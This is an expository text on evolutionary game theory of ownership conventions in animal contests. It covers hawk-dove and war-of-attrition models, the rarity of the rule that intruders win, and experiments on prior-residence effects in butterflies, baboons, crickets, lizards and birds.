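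Hinsch and Komdeur tested this feedback in simulations of 500 owners and 500 floaters over 20,000 generations. At the start, owners never defended and floaters ignored aggressiveness. Each floater visited territories within a home range of 20 and could learn how often each owner attacked. When floaters could not evolve to use this information, owners evolved to defend only if fights did very little harm. When floaters could evolve to use it, defence became common and theft rare even if fights were very harmful. This could happen even when attacks did not reduce the amount stolen.

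When fights were especially harmful to owners, defence often failed to evolve. It recovered when 10% of individuals were "tough" and suffered only a fifth of the usual harm when fighting as owners, because floaters then had more variation to respond to. It also recovered when floaters could compare two territories before deciding whether to steal.

These results apply to resources that an owner and a thief can share, such as a carcass or the food on a territory, not to contests over an entire territory. They also require that intruders can find resources elsewhere. In the example, a thief that could find nothing elsewhere would still gain 1 unit by stealing from an owner that was certain to attack, so the threat would not deter it.

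## Why conventions favour owners over intruders

In the basic hawk-dove game, a rule that intruders win is exactly as stable as a rule that owners win. In nature, however, owners in many species keep what they hold with little serious fighting, while reports of owners giving way without a contest are few and doubtful. Something outside the basic game must therefore favour owners. In the model of territory owners and floaters, the changing number of rivals did so, and the rule that intruders win (the anti-bourgeois convention) rarely evolved from a population in which every animal fought. Biologists have proposed several other explanations. In some of them, owners have an advantage from the start, so ownership is not an arbitrary cue like a coin toss.

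### A small advantage for owners

Maynard Smith and Parker considered a war of attrition in which winning is worth more to the owner than to the intruder, say 5 rather than 3. If everyone ignores these roles, each contestant chooses at random how long to persist, as if the resource were always worth the average of 4, and the average net gain is zero.

Now a mutant appears that persists as owner until it has lost 5, and leaves at once as intruder. As owner, it wins whenever its opponent's limit is below 5, which happens about 71% of the time. Its average gain over both roles is

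½ × (5 − 4) × (1 − exp(−5/4)) ≈ 0.36.

A mutant with the reverse rule, the intruder rule, persists when winning is worth only 3. This changes 5 − 4 to 3 − 4, and the mutant loses 0.36 on average. The owner rule can therefore invade a population that ignores roles, but the intruder rule cannot. This is true however small the difference in value, although a smaller difference slows the invasion.

A small difference in strength has the same effect in the hawk-dove game. If V = 4, C = 10 and owners win 55% of fights, the average payoff is 1.2 in a population that escalates 40% of the time regardless of role. A lone bourgeois player in that population averages 1.34, and a lone anti-bourgeois player averages 1.06.

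The intruder rule would still be stable if a population arrived at it. In the war of attrition, an owner gains nothing by outlasting an intruder that is ready to lose more than 5. In the hawk-dove example, an owner that is certain to be attacked should give way unless it would win more than 71% of fights. Maynard Smith and Parker argue that the owner rule has a larger "zone of attraction", meaning that more starting populations evolve towards it.

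This explanation assumes that owners have an advantage. If intruders were usually hungrier or stronger, the same calculation would favour a rule that intruders win. But the advantage can determine which convention evolves even when it is far too small to settle a contest by itself.

### The cost of changing places

Another explanation concerns repeated meetings between the same two animals. Under the intruder rule, the animal that has just lost its territory is the intruder at the next meeting, so it takes the territory back. The two swap places every time they meet, which biologists call infinite regress. Yee attributes the rarity of the intruder rule to the disadvantage of moving so often.

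The mathematician Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and the biologist Thomas Sherratt turned this verbal argument into a model. After each encounter, the same two animals meet again with probability w, so they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. Whenever a territory changes hands, both the animal taking it over and the animal giving it up suffer a loss. If w is 0.9 and each of these losses is 1, a pair following the intruder rule can expect ten meetings and a combined loss of 20, while a pair following the owner rule loses nothing.

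In the model, the owner rule is the only stable convention if both w and the cost of fighting are high enough. The thresholds depend on the costs of taking over and giving up a territory. Below them, the intruder rule can survive even though it is wasteful, because an owner that refuses to leave has to fight an intruder that is sure to attack, and the fight may cost it more than the moves it would avoid by staying.

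A later version of the model allows stable mixtures of strategies, which produce partial respect for owners. Suppose a bourgeois owner meets a hawk and w is again 0.9. The owner fights at every meeting until it loses, which takes 1.8 fights on average if the two are equally strong. From then on it is the intruder and gives way, so the hawk keeps the territory without a fight for the remaining 8.2 meetings. If half the population are hawks and half are bourgeois, intruders respect owners in about 70% of all encounters, even though hawks never do. As w and the cost of fighting rise together, a population that starts with no respect for owners can evolve any degree of it.

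The model does not require owners to be stronger or to have better territories, but owners still have more at stake because of the cost of moving. With V = 4 and a cost of 1 per move, an owner that gives way is 5 worse off than if it had stayed, while the intruder that replaces it gains only 3. Infinite regress is therefore partly another source of the unequal values in Maynard Smith and Parker's argument, and repeated meetings make it matter more.

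### Intruders that think they are owners

The basic game also assumes that both animals always know which one is the owner. An intruder could easily get this wrong if it arrives while the owner is away. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, allowed intruders to make this mistake and found that such mistakes can widen the range of conditions that favour the owner rule.

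Mistakes about ownership can make the intruder rule unstable. Under this rule, intruders normally attack, but one that takes itself for the owner only displays, so an owner that escalates will sometimes keep the resource without a fight. Suppose that V is 9, C is 10 and one intruder in five makes the mistake. An owner that gives way averages 0.9, because it wins half of its encounters with mistaken intruders. An owner that escalates averages 1.4, so the intruder rule is no longer stable. With V = 4, the same rate of mistakes leaves both conventions stable, because the resource is worth too little for an owner to risk a fight.

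Mistakes about ownership also cause fights under the owner rule, since both animals may act as owners. They help that rule only relative to the intruder rule, and only because the model lets intruders mistake themselves for owners but never the reverse. In the basic hawk-dove game, errors in the opposite direction would favour the intruder rule by exactly as much. One-sided errors are plausible, since an animal sitting on a territory has little reason to doubt that it holds it.

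The three researchers also added mistakes to a longer game that Mesterton-Gibbons published in 1992. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams describe the original version in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998). Each animal needs a site to reproduce and has an unpredictable number of periods in which to find one. There are more sites than animals, but they search at random, so an animal may find only occupied sites. It can then move on or fight for the site. The loser of a fight is too badly injured to search again, and even the winner may be hurt and reproduce less.

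If predators are likely to cut short an animal's search for an empty site, everyone fights. If predation gradually falls, avoiding a fight becomes worthwhile because there is more time to search. Among these hawks, a bourgeois mutant differs only in moving on when it is an intruder, and an anti-bourgeois mutant differs only in leaving when it is an owner. The population evolves to the bourgeois rule if owners are much more likely than intruders to win fights, but to the anti-bourgeois rule if owners have only a small advantage.

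This weakens Maynard Smith and Parker's conclusion, because here a slight advantage for owners is not enough. In the 1992 game, owners had to be intrinsically more likely to win for the owner rule to be the only stable convention. If contestants sometimes make mistakes about ownership, the rule can evolve without that advantage. Even so, *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* concludes that mistakes do not fully explain why the intruder rule is extremely rare.

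### When visitors choose their hosts

When individuals can choose whom to visit, the convention that emerges may instead favour the visitor over the owner. In simulations by Foley and colleagues, agents that visited each other at random split evenly between the two conventions. In the main simulations, agents also learned whom to visit, and the convention that favours the visitor was by far the most common outcome.

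Each agent has a weight for every possible host and for each action, and chooses among its options in proportion to these weights. After each round, all weights shrink by 1%, and then the payoff from each chosen option is added to its weight. Agents choose at random 1% of the time. Visitors learn where to go and how to behave there, while hosts learn only how to behave because they can't control who visits them.

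The visitor rule usually develops in several steps:

1. By chance, one host displays more often than others. Visitors do well there, so they return and learn to escalate.
2. The host faces more and more hawks. Giving way earns it something and fighting earns it nothing, so it learns always to display at home.
3. Several such hosts, or hubs, discover each other through random choices. Each learns to escalate when it visits another hub while still displaying at home, which is the anti-bourgeois strategy.
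4. The rest of the population learns the same rule. Every host is then equally good to visit, and the hubs disappear.

If agents make no random choices, populations tend to stop before the last step, with a few anti-bourgeois hubs surrounded by visitors that always escalate.

Foley and colleagues ran the simulations for a million rounds and found the same pattern in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. The visitor rule often prevailed even when hosts had somewhat more to gain by escalating and the owner rule would therefore have given a higher total payoff. The owner rule became the usual result only when payoffs favoured it strongly, whereas for Maynard Smith and Parker a small advantage for owners was decisive.

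The model assumes that visitors can seek out hosts that give way, while hosts cannot turn visitors away, and this breaks the tie in favour of intruders. It also assumes that giving way does little harm. A host that concedes either stays where it is or easily finds another place, and no animal dies or loses every chance to breed. The model therefore fits minor concessions better than it fits a bird losing its only territory. Foley and colleagues accept that severe scarcity could change the result.

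They conclude that ownership is probably widespread because holding a territory or resource is valuable in itself, not because ownership is a convenient way to avoid conflict. This challenges Hume's view of possession as a convention. If avoiding quarrels were all that mattered, we might expect people who could choose their company to settle more often on the opposite rule, that owners give way to intruders. But Hume assumed that goods are scarce and easily taken, and the model leaves out severe scarcity. The result is therefore evidence against treating ownership as an arbitrary choice between two equally good rules, but it does not show that a rule of possession fails to keep the peace under Hume's conditions.

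Two of the four researchers, Smead and Forber, describe the resulting dilemma in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022). When the stakes are low, respect for ownership is a true convention but rarely evolves. When they are high, it usually evolves but is not a convention, because the value of the resource explains it. They argue that a conventional norm can still have a non-conventional origin. For example, respect for owners might spread because owners have more to lose, then persist after that difference disappears because the owner rule is stable without it.

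### Animals in which intruders seem to win

The best-known possible example of the intruder rule is *Oecobius civitas*, a tiny Mexican spider that lives on the undersides of rocks. J. Wesley Burgess reported in 1976 that a spider driven from its retreat may run into a neighbour's. The neighbour leaves without attacking and looks for another retreat, perhaps displacing a third spider. This continues until a spider finds an empty retreat.

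Several of the forces that favour owners may be weak in this species. A displaced spider moves on to a third animal instead of returning to the one that displaced it, so the same two need not keep swapping places. If empty retreats are easy to find, a spider also loses little by leaving. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams suggested that the spider might be a rare case in which owners have almost no advantage in a fight, as their account of the 1992 game requires. They called this conjecture, because nobody had measured how often owners would win. Measuring this would require provoking real fights in a very reclusive animal.

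Living in a colony does not by itself produce a convention in which intruders win. *Parawixia bistriata*, a colonial spider of tropical America, builds individual webs each evening on shared scaffolding. Once a spider has started its web, it repels others on the nearby lines by bouncing. *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata* reports that the intruder left without a fight in 93% of cases.

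Biologists have also suggested captive goldeye, a North American freshwater fish, as an exception. This case is hard to interpret because a fish that gives way in a tank cannot leave to look for another place, as a displaced owner does in most of these models.

Parasitoid wasps, whose larvae feed on and kill another insect, allow better tests because females fight over hosts in the laboratory. Researchers had reported possible wins for intruders in one species, *Goniozus legneri*. In *The elusive paradox*, Bentley, Hull and colleagues (2009) re-examined its contests, taking account of the females' body size and the host's value to each, which varied with the age of the brood the owner had already laid on it. Both size and value influenced who won, and the outcomes generally made sense in those terms. The wasps' attacks showed only weak respect for either role, owner or intruder.

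An intruder may win because it is larger or needs the host more, so its victory alone does not show that the species follows the intruder rule. Evidence for the rule would have to show owners giving way without a fight to intruders that have no such advantage.

*Wait or fight?* describes an experiment on the wasp *Eupelmus vuilleti* that varied how long one female had been on a host before a second arrived. When the first had been there only briefly, both fought, and the female that valued the host more won, whether or not she was the owner. Hardy and Mesterton-Gibbons (2023), in *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality*, found the same tendency across parasitoid wasps. Larger females usually win, and so do females carrying more eggs, probably because they can make more use of a host.

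## What happens when both contestants think they are the owner

Under the owner rule, if two animals both think they are the owner, both will escalate. How often this happens determines how much fighting the rule prevents and whether the rule can last. Biologists have caused this confusion by letting two animals each hold the same site or mate, to see whether they would fight.

### Mistaking the role or misjudging the fight

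Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish an animal that mistakes its role from one that knows its role but is unsure who would win a fight. If both animals know their roles, the intruder leaves, whether owners would win 50% or 70% of fights. If the intruder thinks it is the owner, the two fight even if owners always win.

Some mistakes lead to fewer fights than others. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model, half the animals are large and half are small, and large animals always beat small ones. Each contestant misjudges its opponent's relative size a third of the time, but never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one. The stable strategy is to escalate against opponents that look smaller and display to those that look larger. For V = 4 and C = 10, an animal that thinks its opponent is the same size escalates only 4% of the time, and fights occur in about 2% of contests. Most of these fights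 are between equals that each think the other is smaller.

Owners and intruders have no middle category of this kind. An animal that mistakes its role does the opposite of what the convention requires.

### How many mistakes a convention can survive

Suppose each contestant independently mistakes its role with probability e. A fight occurs when the owner is right about its role and the intruder is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e). The table shows the results for e = 0.1, V = 4 and C = 10.

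| Owner thinks it is | Intruder thinks it is | Share of contests | Result | Average payoff per contestant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Intruder | 81% | Owner keeps the resource | 2 |
| Owner | Owner | 9% | Both escalate | −3 |
| Intruder | Intruder | 9% | Both display | 2 |
| Intruder | Owner | 1% | Intruder takes the resource | 2 |

Mistakes lower the average payoff from 2 to 0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × (−3) = 1.55.

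For the convention to last, each animal must do best by following it, given the role it believes it has. An animal believes it is the owner in half of its contests, and in a fraction e(1 − e) of all contests its opponent believes the same. An apparent owner therefore meets an opponent that will escalate with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18% in the example. As in the basic hawk-dove game, escalating pays only if this probability is below V/C, so the convention requires

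2e(1 − e) < V/C.

With V/C = 0.4, this fails once e exceeds about 0.28.

For the convention to hold, apparent intruders must also do better by retreating than by escalating. This requires the probability that their opponents escalate, 1 − 2e(1 − e), to be greater than V/C. It always is if V is less than half of C, but for more valuable resources this becomes the stricter condition. If V is 9 and C is 10, the convention fails once e exceeds about 0.05, because enough opponents then give way that apparent intruders do better by escalating.

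The convention can survive even when it no longer benefits the population. If each animal mistakes its role with probability e = 0.2, animals fight in 16% of contests and receive an average payoff of 1.2, the same as if everyone ignored ownership. At e = 0.25, their average payoff falls to 1.06. The convention still spreads, because an animal that ignores ownership and escalates 40% of the time averages only 0.8 against opponents that follow the rule.

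Above e = 0.28, the convention weakens gradually. Apparent intruders still retreat, but apparent owners escalate only about 95% of the time at e = 0.3, and this rate falls towards 80% as e approaches 0.5. At e = 0.5, an animal's belief about its role is no better than a guess. Since animals believe they are owners half the time, they escalate in 40% of contests overall, as they do in the game without roles.

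The economist Reinhard Selten proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980) that a stable strategy cannot involve randomising if two opponents always have different roles. His theorem does not rule out the partly random behaviour described above, because two animals that both believe they are owners have the same role as far as either can tell.

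For contests in which roles do not affect payoffs, *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the stable outcomes in Selten's model match the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and leave a player strictly worse off if it ignores its signal. A player's apparent role is such a signal, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

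Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, found that random-looking behaviour tends to persist when players often misidentify their roles and small variations in payoffs matter relatively more. When players identify their roles precisely and these variations are unimportant, other strategies can easily displace it.

### Mistakes in waiting contests

In a war of attrition, the owner rule works only if owners are ready to lose more than V before giving up. But if every intruder leaves at once, the owners' limit is never tested. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) that selection then has no effect on this limit, so it can drift. If it drifts below V, the convention fails.

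Occasional mistakes prevent this drift because they cause contests in which owners have to persist. Parker and Rubenstein found that these mistakes also eliminate one of the two conventions if the roles differ in value or fighting ability.

To see why, suppose again that winning is worth 5 to the owner and 3 to the intruder, and that a population follows the intruder rule with rare mistakes. A long contest begins only when both animals believe they are the intruder. Each is equally likely to be the one that is wrong, so winning is worth 4 to each on average, and they behave as in an ordinary war of attrition over a resource worth 4. Each quits with probability d/4 while the cost rises by a small amount d.

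Under the intruder rule, an owner that knows it is the owner gains 5 × d/4 on average by staying while the cost rises by d. This is more than d, so the owner should stay, which makes the intruder rule unstable. Under the owner rule, an intruder in the corresponding position would gain only 3 × d/4, which is less than d, so it should leave at once, and the owner rule remains stable. Without mistakes about ownership, the intruder rule could also be stable, but only because contests would never test how long intruders were prepared to persist.

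Contestants may also differ in how fast they accumulate losses during a fight. If V is the value of winning and K is the loss per minute, Parker and Rubenstein's rule is that the animal with the higher V/K should fight and the other should retreat. Suppose winning is worth 5 to an owner that loses 1 per minute, and 6 to an intruder that loses 2 per minute. The owner could persist for five minutes before its losses equalled the value of winning, but the intruder could persist for only three, so the intruder should leave even though it values the resource more. When the two ratios are similar and hard to judge, animals may follow the owner rule, provided owners usually have the higher ratio.

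The hawk-dove game is less sensitive to small differences in value. With C = 10 and mistakes in 10% of cases, an apparent owner under the intruder rule meets an opponent that escalates 82% of the time, so raising the value of winning from 4 to 5 does not make it worthwhile to fight back. More generally, Riechert and Hammerstein (1983) suggest in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context* that stranger conventions can be stable when animals have only a few distinct options, but that only common-sense conventions, such as letting the owner or the stronger animal win, seem possible when animals can finely adjust their level of aggression.

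If mistakes are more common, apparent intruders no longer leave at once, because one that stays slightly longer can win when its opponent also believes itself to be the intruder. With V = 4 for both roles and e = 0.1, apparent intruders choose limits between 0 and about 0.8, and apparent owners choose higher limits. The average payoff is about 1.4, compared with 2 when nobody makes mistakes and 0 when contestants have no roles.

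These results assume that both contestants know how much each role gains by winning. *The asymmetric war of attrition* (Hammerstein and Parker, 1981) also analyzes contests in which both sides know who has more to gain. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) instead assumed that each contestant knows only how much it would itself gain by winning. They found that even a visible difference with no effect on payoffs can then divide a population into an aggressive group and a passive one.

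Passive animals still fight hard in some contests. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. In one of the many possible equilibria, a passive animal that values the resource at 0.9 gives up at the same time as an aggressive animal that values it at 0.5, and passive animals win about 18% of contests against aggressive ones.

Nalebuff and Riley also describe how these arbitrary conventions disappear if any animal in a contest has a small chance of becoming enraged and never giving up. All the others must then eventually quit, and those with the highest possible value must quit at the same time in both groups. If the two groups have the same spread of values, the only equilibrium is the one in which they behave alike. In waiting contests, a convention based on an irrelevant difference may therefore depend on every animal having a limit to how long it will wait.

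### Experiments that create two owners

If animals follow an ownership rule, two animals that both have reason to think they are the owner should fight. Maynard Smith and Parker report an unpublished experiment by Gilbert on *Papilio zelicaon*, a swallowtail butterfly in California. Males occupy hilltops, where virgin females come to mate, and there are more males than hilltops. A male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally retreats after a short challenge.

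Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks, Gilbert released both there on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other before one withdrew. Maynard Smith and Parker took this as evidence that prior occupancy settles these contests, since they saw no obvious reason for an owner to be stronger or have more to gain.

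However, this was a single contest, and each male had spent about seven days on the hilltop. Both may have learned that it was a good place to find females and fought longer because they valued it more. Male speckled wood butterflies persist longer after meeting females near a territory, according to Leimar and McNamara. A better test would use two males that knew the hilltop equally well, but only one of which currently held it. If they followed an ownership rule, the non-owner should leave quickly, but if how long they fought depended on the site's value to them, the contest should still be long.

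Experiments on hamadryas baboons separate some of these explanations. A male hamadryas keeps one or several females permanently. The primatologist Hans Kummer found that when he removed a male from a wild troop, other males took over his females, and when the original male returned, the males fought over them. Both sides then had some claim to ownership, but the returning male was also trying to recover established mates, who may have been worth an unusually hard fight.

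Kummer also tested what happens when ownership is clear. He put a male together with a female he had never met and gave them 15 minutes to form a bond while a second male watched. The second male avoided conflict when Kummer let him in, and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the test with the same two males and a different female, but reversed the males' roles. Again, the male who had arrived first kept the female.

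Neither a difference in strength nor a lasting dominance relationship between the males easily explains this result, because either should have favoured the same male both times. A difference in the female's value to each male is harder to rule out. Maynard Smith and Parker acknowledge that the first male might have slightly more to gain because he has already put effort into winning the female's acceptance. They give no sample size for either of Kummer's experiments.

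In a larger experiment, on the damselfly *Calopteryx maculata*, Marden and Waage (1990, *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*) made both males in each of 13 pairs of neighbours residents of the same territory. Long, escalated contests followed. Winning was more often related to how much fat a male had left at the end than to his size or physical features that affect flight.

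The long fights do not show whether the males were confused about ownership or had both learned to value the territory. But Marden and Waage found the same relationship with fat in 11 natural contests in which a persistent intruder displaced a resident. Fat was highest in young males that had just arrived at the water, and males rarely feed while holding a territory. A young intruder may therefore be able to sustain a longer contest than the resident. This fits Parker and Rubenstein's V/K rule better than a convention based on ownership alone, under which an intruder should leave no matter how much fat it has.

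## Why residents win animal contests

In animals from sea urchins to mammals, the first individual to arrive at a site tends to win contests over it. Biologists call this the prior-residence effect. An ownership convention would produce it, but residents would also win if they were stronger than intruders or had more to gain from the site. Kokko and colleagues trace the first report of the effect to a 1978 study of the speckled wood butterfly. Many biologists took that study as key evidence for a convention, but later work on the same species has largely overturned that interpretation.

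### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations can be tested against each other because they predict different behaviour in the same situations.

| Situation | Convention | Residents are stronger | Residents value the site more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fights | Very short, even between equals | Short if one animal is clearly stronger, long if they are evenly matched | Long if the intruder values the site nearly as much as the owner does |
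| An owner returns after a newcomer has replaced it | The newcomer wins quickly, or both fight hard if both think they are the owner | The stronger animal wins, usually the original owner | The newcomer's chances rise with the time it has held the site |
| A weak owner faces a strong intruder | The owner usually keeps the site without a fight | The intruder wins | The owner can win by accepting higher losses |

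An ownership convention gives a weak owner only limited protection, because an intruder benefits from attacking when it can tell that it is very likely to win.

Residents that win because they are stronger can also appear to be following a convention, if holding the site is what makes them stronger. Butterflies warm up by basking in a sunny territory, and an animal inside a burrow is in a better position to fight than one outside. A newcomer then gains the advantage as soon as it takes over the site, just as it would under an ownership rule.

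### The speckled wood butterfly

Nick Davies studied speckled wood butterflies near Oxford in the summer of 1976, and Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the study in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. A male would perch in a patch of sunlight and follow it across the woodland floor as the sun moved. When another male came down from the canopy, the two flew in a spiral for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

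Davies first checked that the intruders wanted the patches. Whenever he removed an owner, the next male to arrive settled in the patch and began to defend it. When he then released the original owners, the newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the patch for hours. From his experience with wagtails, Davies had expected the original owners to evict the newcomers easily.

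This rapid reversal is what we would expect if owners won by convention. If they won because they were stronger, the original owner should have won again. The newcomer also had little time to learn about the site, and Davies suggested that such knowledge could not build up anyway because the patch kept moving.

Davies also managed to slip a second male into an occupied patch in five cases without the owner noticing. When the two males eventually met, they fought far harder than usual, as expected if each took itself to be the owner. He did not record which males won these fights.

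Later observations contradicted the main result. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) found that filmed fights over sunlit patches averaged 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and were shorter afterwards. Leimar and McNamara report that owners that left for a while typically recaptured their patch from a newcomer after an aerial contest.

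Davies now thinks that territories in his wood were too plentiful to be worth a long fight, since most males from the canopy eventually got one. Contests are longer where territories are scarcer. The abundance of territories explains why one male left so quickly, but not why the returning owner was always the one to leave.

Body temperature could explain that. In 1998, Stutt and Willmer proposed that the hotter male wins, and a male that Davies kept in a net might have cooled down while the newcomer basked in the sun. As a control, Davies had released some owners onto empty patches. They quickly resumed their places, but this did not test whether they could still win a fight. Van Dyck and Matthysen, in *Thermoregulatory differences between phenotypes in the speckled wood butterfly*, found that paler males, which are mainly territorial, were warmer on average than darker males, which tend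 to patrol. Davies had not considered temperature because males in the canopy were in warm sunshine too. That is a good reason to doubt that ordinary intruders were colder than owners, but it does not apply to males kept in a net.

For *Residency effects in animal contests*, Kemp and Wiklund (2004) ran a series of experiments on two populations and rejected both temperature and an arbitrary convention as explanations for residents' wins. They concluded that the more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that each win then makes another more likely. This would explain why owners retake their territories. It does not explain Davies's reversals, but he acknowledges that captivity may have caused them. He told Sridhar that he had adopted the convention as an explanation too quickly and now expects ownership to reflect real differences in fighting ability.

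### Males that have just met females

Holding a sunlit patch can help a male butterfly find mates. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let virgin females choose between a resident and a non-resident male in a large enclosure with one sunlit patch. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males usually discovered females that were flying through the sunlight.

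In 2010, Bergman, Olofsson and Wiklund tested whether experiencing this benefit makes a male fight harder. BugBlog's *Knowledge is power for the sun spot owners* (2011) describes how they released two males in an outdoor cage, waited for one to take the best patch, and removed him. The loser then held the patch for 30 minutes, either alone (30 males) or with repeated visits from a female (30 males).

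When the original winner returned, half of the males that had met females defeated him, after longer and more intense fights. Most of the males that had been alone lost quickly.

The results for males that had been alone are evidence against a convention that favours the current holder. These males had held the patch for 30 minutes, far longer than Davies's newcomers needed, yet the returning male usually won. Greater strength or aggressiveness can explain why he won, but not why meeting a female changed the result. Warmth can't explain that change either, because both groups had the same time to bask. A male's own qualities and his recent experience therefore both seem to affect who wins.

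### Contests as mistaken courtship

These explanations all assume that the butterflies know they are competing with another male. Takeuchi (2016) questions this in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*. Butterflies have no weapons and seldom touch during these flights, so it is unclear how one male could make another worse off for staying. Takeuchi proposes that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female. When one decides that the chance is too small to justify chasing, it leaves, and the other keeps the territory.

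Takeuchi's main evidence comes from species whose males gather around a pupa shortly before a female emerges. These males do not drive each other away, although only one can mate with her at a time. If aerial chases served to expel rivals, males should use them here too. Males of *Heliconius sara* both defend territories and gather around pupae, so the difference cannot simply be that some species are more aggressive. According to Takeuchi, males at a pupa do not chase each other because they do not mistake each other for females.

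Experiments that change a male's appearance give this idea some support. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* discusses an experiment in which researchers coloured male black swallowtails to look like females. Aerial encounters with these males lasted longer, as expected if their opponents were courting them.

Speckled woods with a red mark also won more contests than those with a green one. The same paper suggests that red made males less attractive, so opponents gave up the chase sooner. Davies had marked his butterflies with spots of several colours and regretted not checking whether the colour mattered.

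Takeuchi's account is hard to test directly because it assumes that males cannot reliably tell the sexes apart in flight. Takeuchi would abandon it if, for example, territorial males attacked intruding males but courted intruding females. Some results fit either view. A male that has just met several females may persist because he values the patch more, or because he expects the next visitor to also be female.

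The account also fits some butterflies better than others. Males of *Actinote pellenea* grab their opponent and fall to the ground in 10% of contests, and larger males tend to win. Takeuchi accepts that ordinary models of fighting may apply to this species.

*Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* complicates Kemp and Wiklund's explanation. In this study of speckled wood butterflies, winners and losers already behaved differently before they met, which fits the idea that some males are inherently more competitive. But males became bolder after a defeat, so losing does not seem to lead to more losses the way Kemp and Wiklund suggest winning leads to more wins.

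### Residents that have more to gain

Great tits showed the pattern that Davies had expected in butterflies. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed resident pairs, let other pairs move in, and then released the original residents. Contests between the two pairs lasted longer than those between residents and ordinary intruders, and were more likely to involve physical fighting. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to win.

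The fights first grew more intense with the replacements' time in residence and then less intense. This makes sense if a territory becomes more valuable to a pair as they settle in. Early on, the replacements place little value on the territory and soon give up. Later, both pairs value it about equally and neither gives way easily. Eventually, the replacements value it more than the original pair does, and the original pair gives up sooner.

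A convention could produce this pattern if birds took time to treat a territory as their own and stopped doing so after a long absence. A simple rule that the current holder wins would not, because the replacements should then win from the start. The original pairs may also have been in worse condition after a longer absence.

Several other studies, including Tobias's 1997 work on robins, also argue that a territory's value to its owner rises with time.

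Possession can quickly change a field cricket's willingness to fight. Male crickets that lose a fight normally avoid other males for hours. Stevenson and Rillich (2012), in *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, report that losers became highly aggressive again after occupying an artificial shelter, and often beat an aggressive intruder. The effect was detectable after two minutes in the shelter and reached its maximum after 15. It had declined 15 minutes after the researchers removed the shelter.

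Darkness alone had no effect, and shelters made of wire or with a transparent roof worked less well than ordinary ones. The effect depended on octopamine, a chemical that acts in insects much as adrenaline and noradrenaline do in mammals. A drug that blocks octopamine receptors eliminated the effect, while drugs that block several related receptors did not.

Octopamine also makes crickets more aggressive after they fly or win a fight, neither of which gives them a site to defend. Stevenson and Rillich suggest that crickets find all these experiences rewarding, and that reward increases their motivation to fight. If so, a cricket does not need to calculate what a shelter is worth. Selection could still have produced the greater aggression of residents, because crickets with a shelter usually have more to gain by fighting. Burrows protect males from predators and help them attract females.

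An animal can also value a resource more than its rival does without having held it longer. *Asymmetric contests over resources for survival and migration* describes a field experiment in which researchers gave bluethroats, small migratory songbirds, unlimited food. At the site where the birds moulted before migration, lean birds won more encounters than fat ones, probably because they were more motivated to fight for food. Neither body size nor prior occupancy predicted which bird was dominant there.

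### Strength and residency together

In most natural populations, residents may be both stronger and more motivated than intruders. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, tested the effects of residency and size separately in the tawny dragon, an Australian lizard. They staged 60 contests using 24 males. They assigned residency and paired residents with larger, smaller and equally large intruders, and also staged contests in enclosures where neither male was resident.

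The larger male won more often when neither was resident, but residents won more often than intruders, even when the resident was smaller. Size had the largest effect in the statistical analysis, but residency and starting the fight also helped a male win, and residents were more likely to start. A small resident that attacked first had both of these advantages, which together outweighed his smaller size.

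The researchers chose which males were residents, so the result cannot be due to stronger males acquiring the territories. Umbers and colleagues also rejected an ownership convention as the explanation, because contests often escalated to wrestling. However, they also report that the lizards settled most contests without physical fighting and seldom bit each other. The contests lasted about 12.6 minutes on average, which is better evidence against a rule that intruders should simply leave. The lizards had lived in their enclosures for months, so residents may have known the site better or valued it more.

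The researchers also counted the lizard with the higher aggression score as the winner, so it is hard to tell whether residency helps a lizard prevail or mainly makes it display more.

Residents can keep a territory and still lose some of what it contains. Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis)*, watched 20 males defend patches of flowers in a Mexican forest. They recorded 197 intrusions in 160 hours, and no resident lost his territory.

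Residents chased intruders of their own species in 50% of cases and intruders of two larger species in 37%. The larger birds often went on feeding anyway. One of these species weighs about 7 grams, twice as much as the residents. Residents were best at preventing intruders of their own species from feeding when the territory was small, perhaps because the intruders were easier to spot.

Whether these residents always won therefore depends on what they were contesting. The larger birds normally feed by moving between scattered flowers rather than defending a patch, so they may have wanted only a meal, and their failure to take over a territory does not show that they respected its owner.

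Abalos, Bartolomé and colleagues (2026), in *Male scent-marks predict fitness via socio-spatial dominance, but not female choice*, compared residency with several other influences on who wins contests between male common wall lizards. They put nine males in each of ten outdoor enclosures, minimising differences in size within each group, and analysed 544 contests. A male at his home site was about three times as likely to win as his opponent, so he would win about 75% of contests if the two were otherwise equal. A male that had won his previous contest was about twice as likely to win the next.

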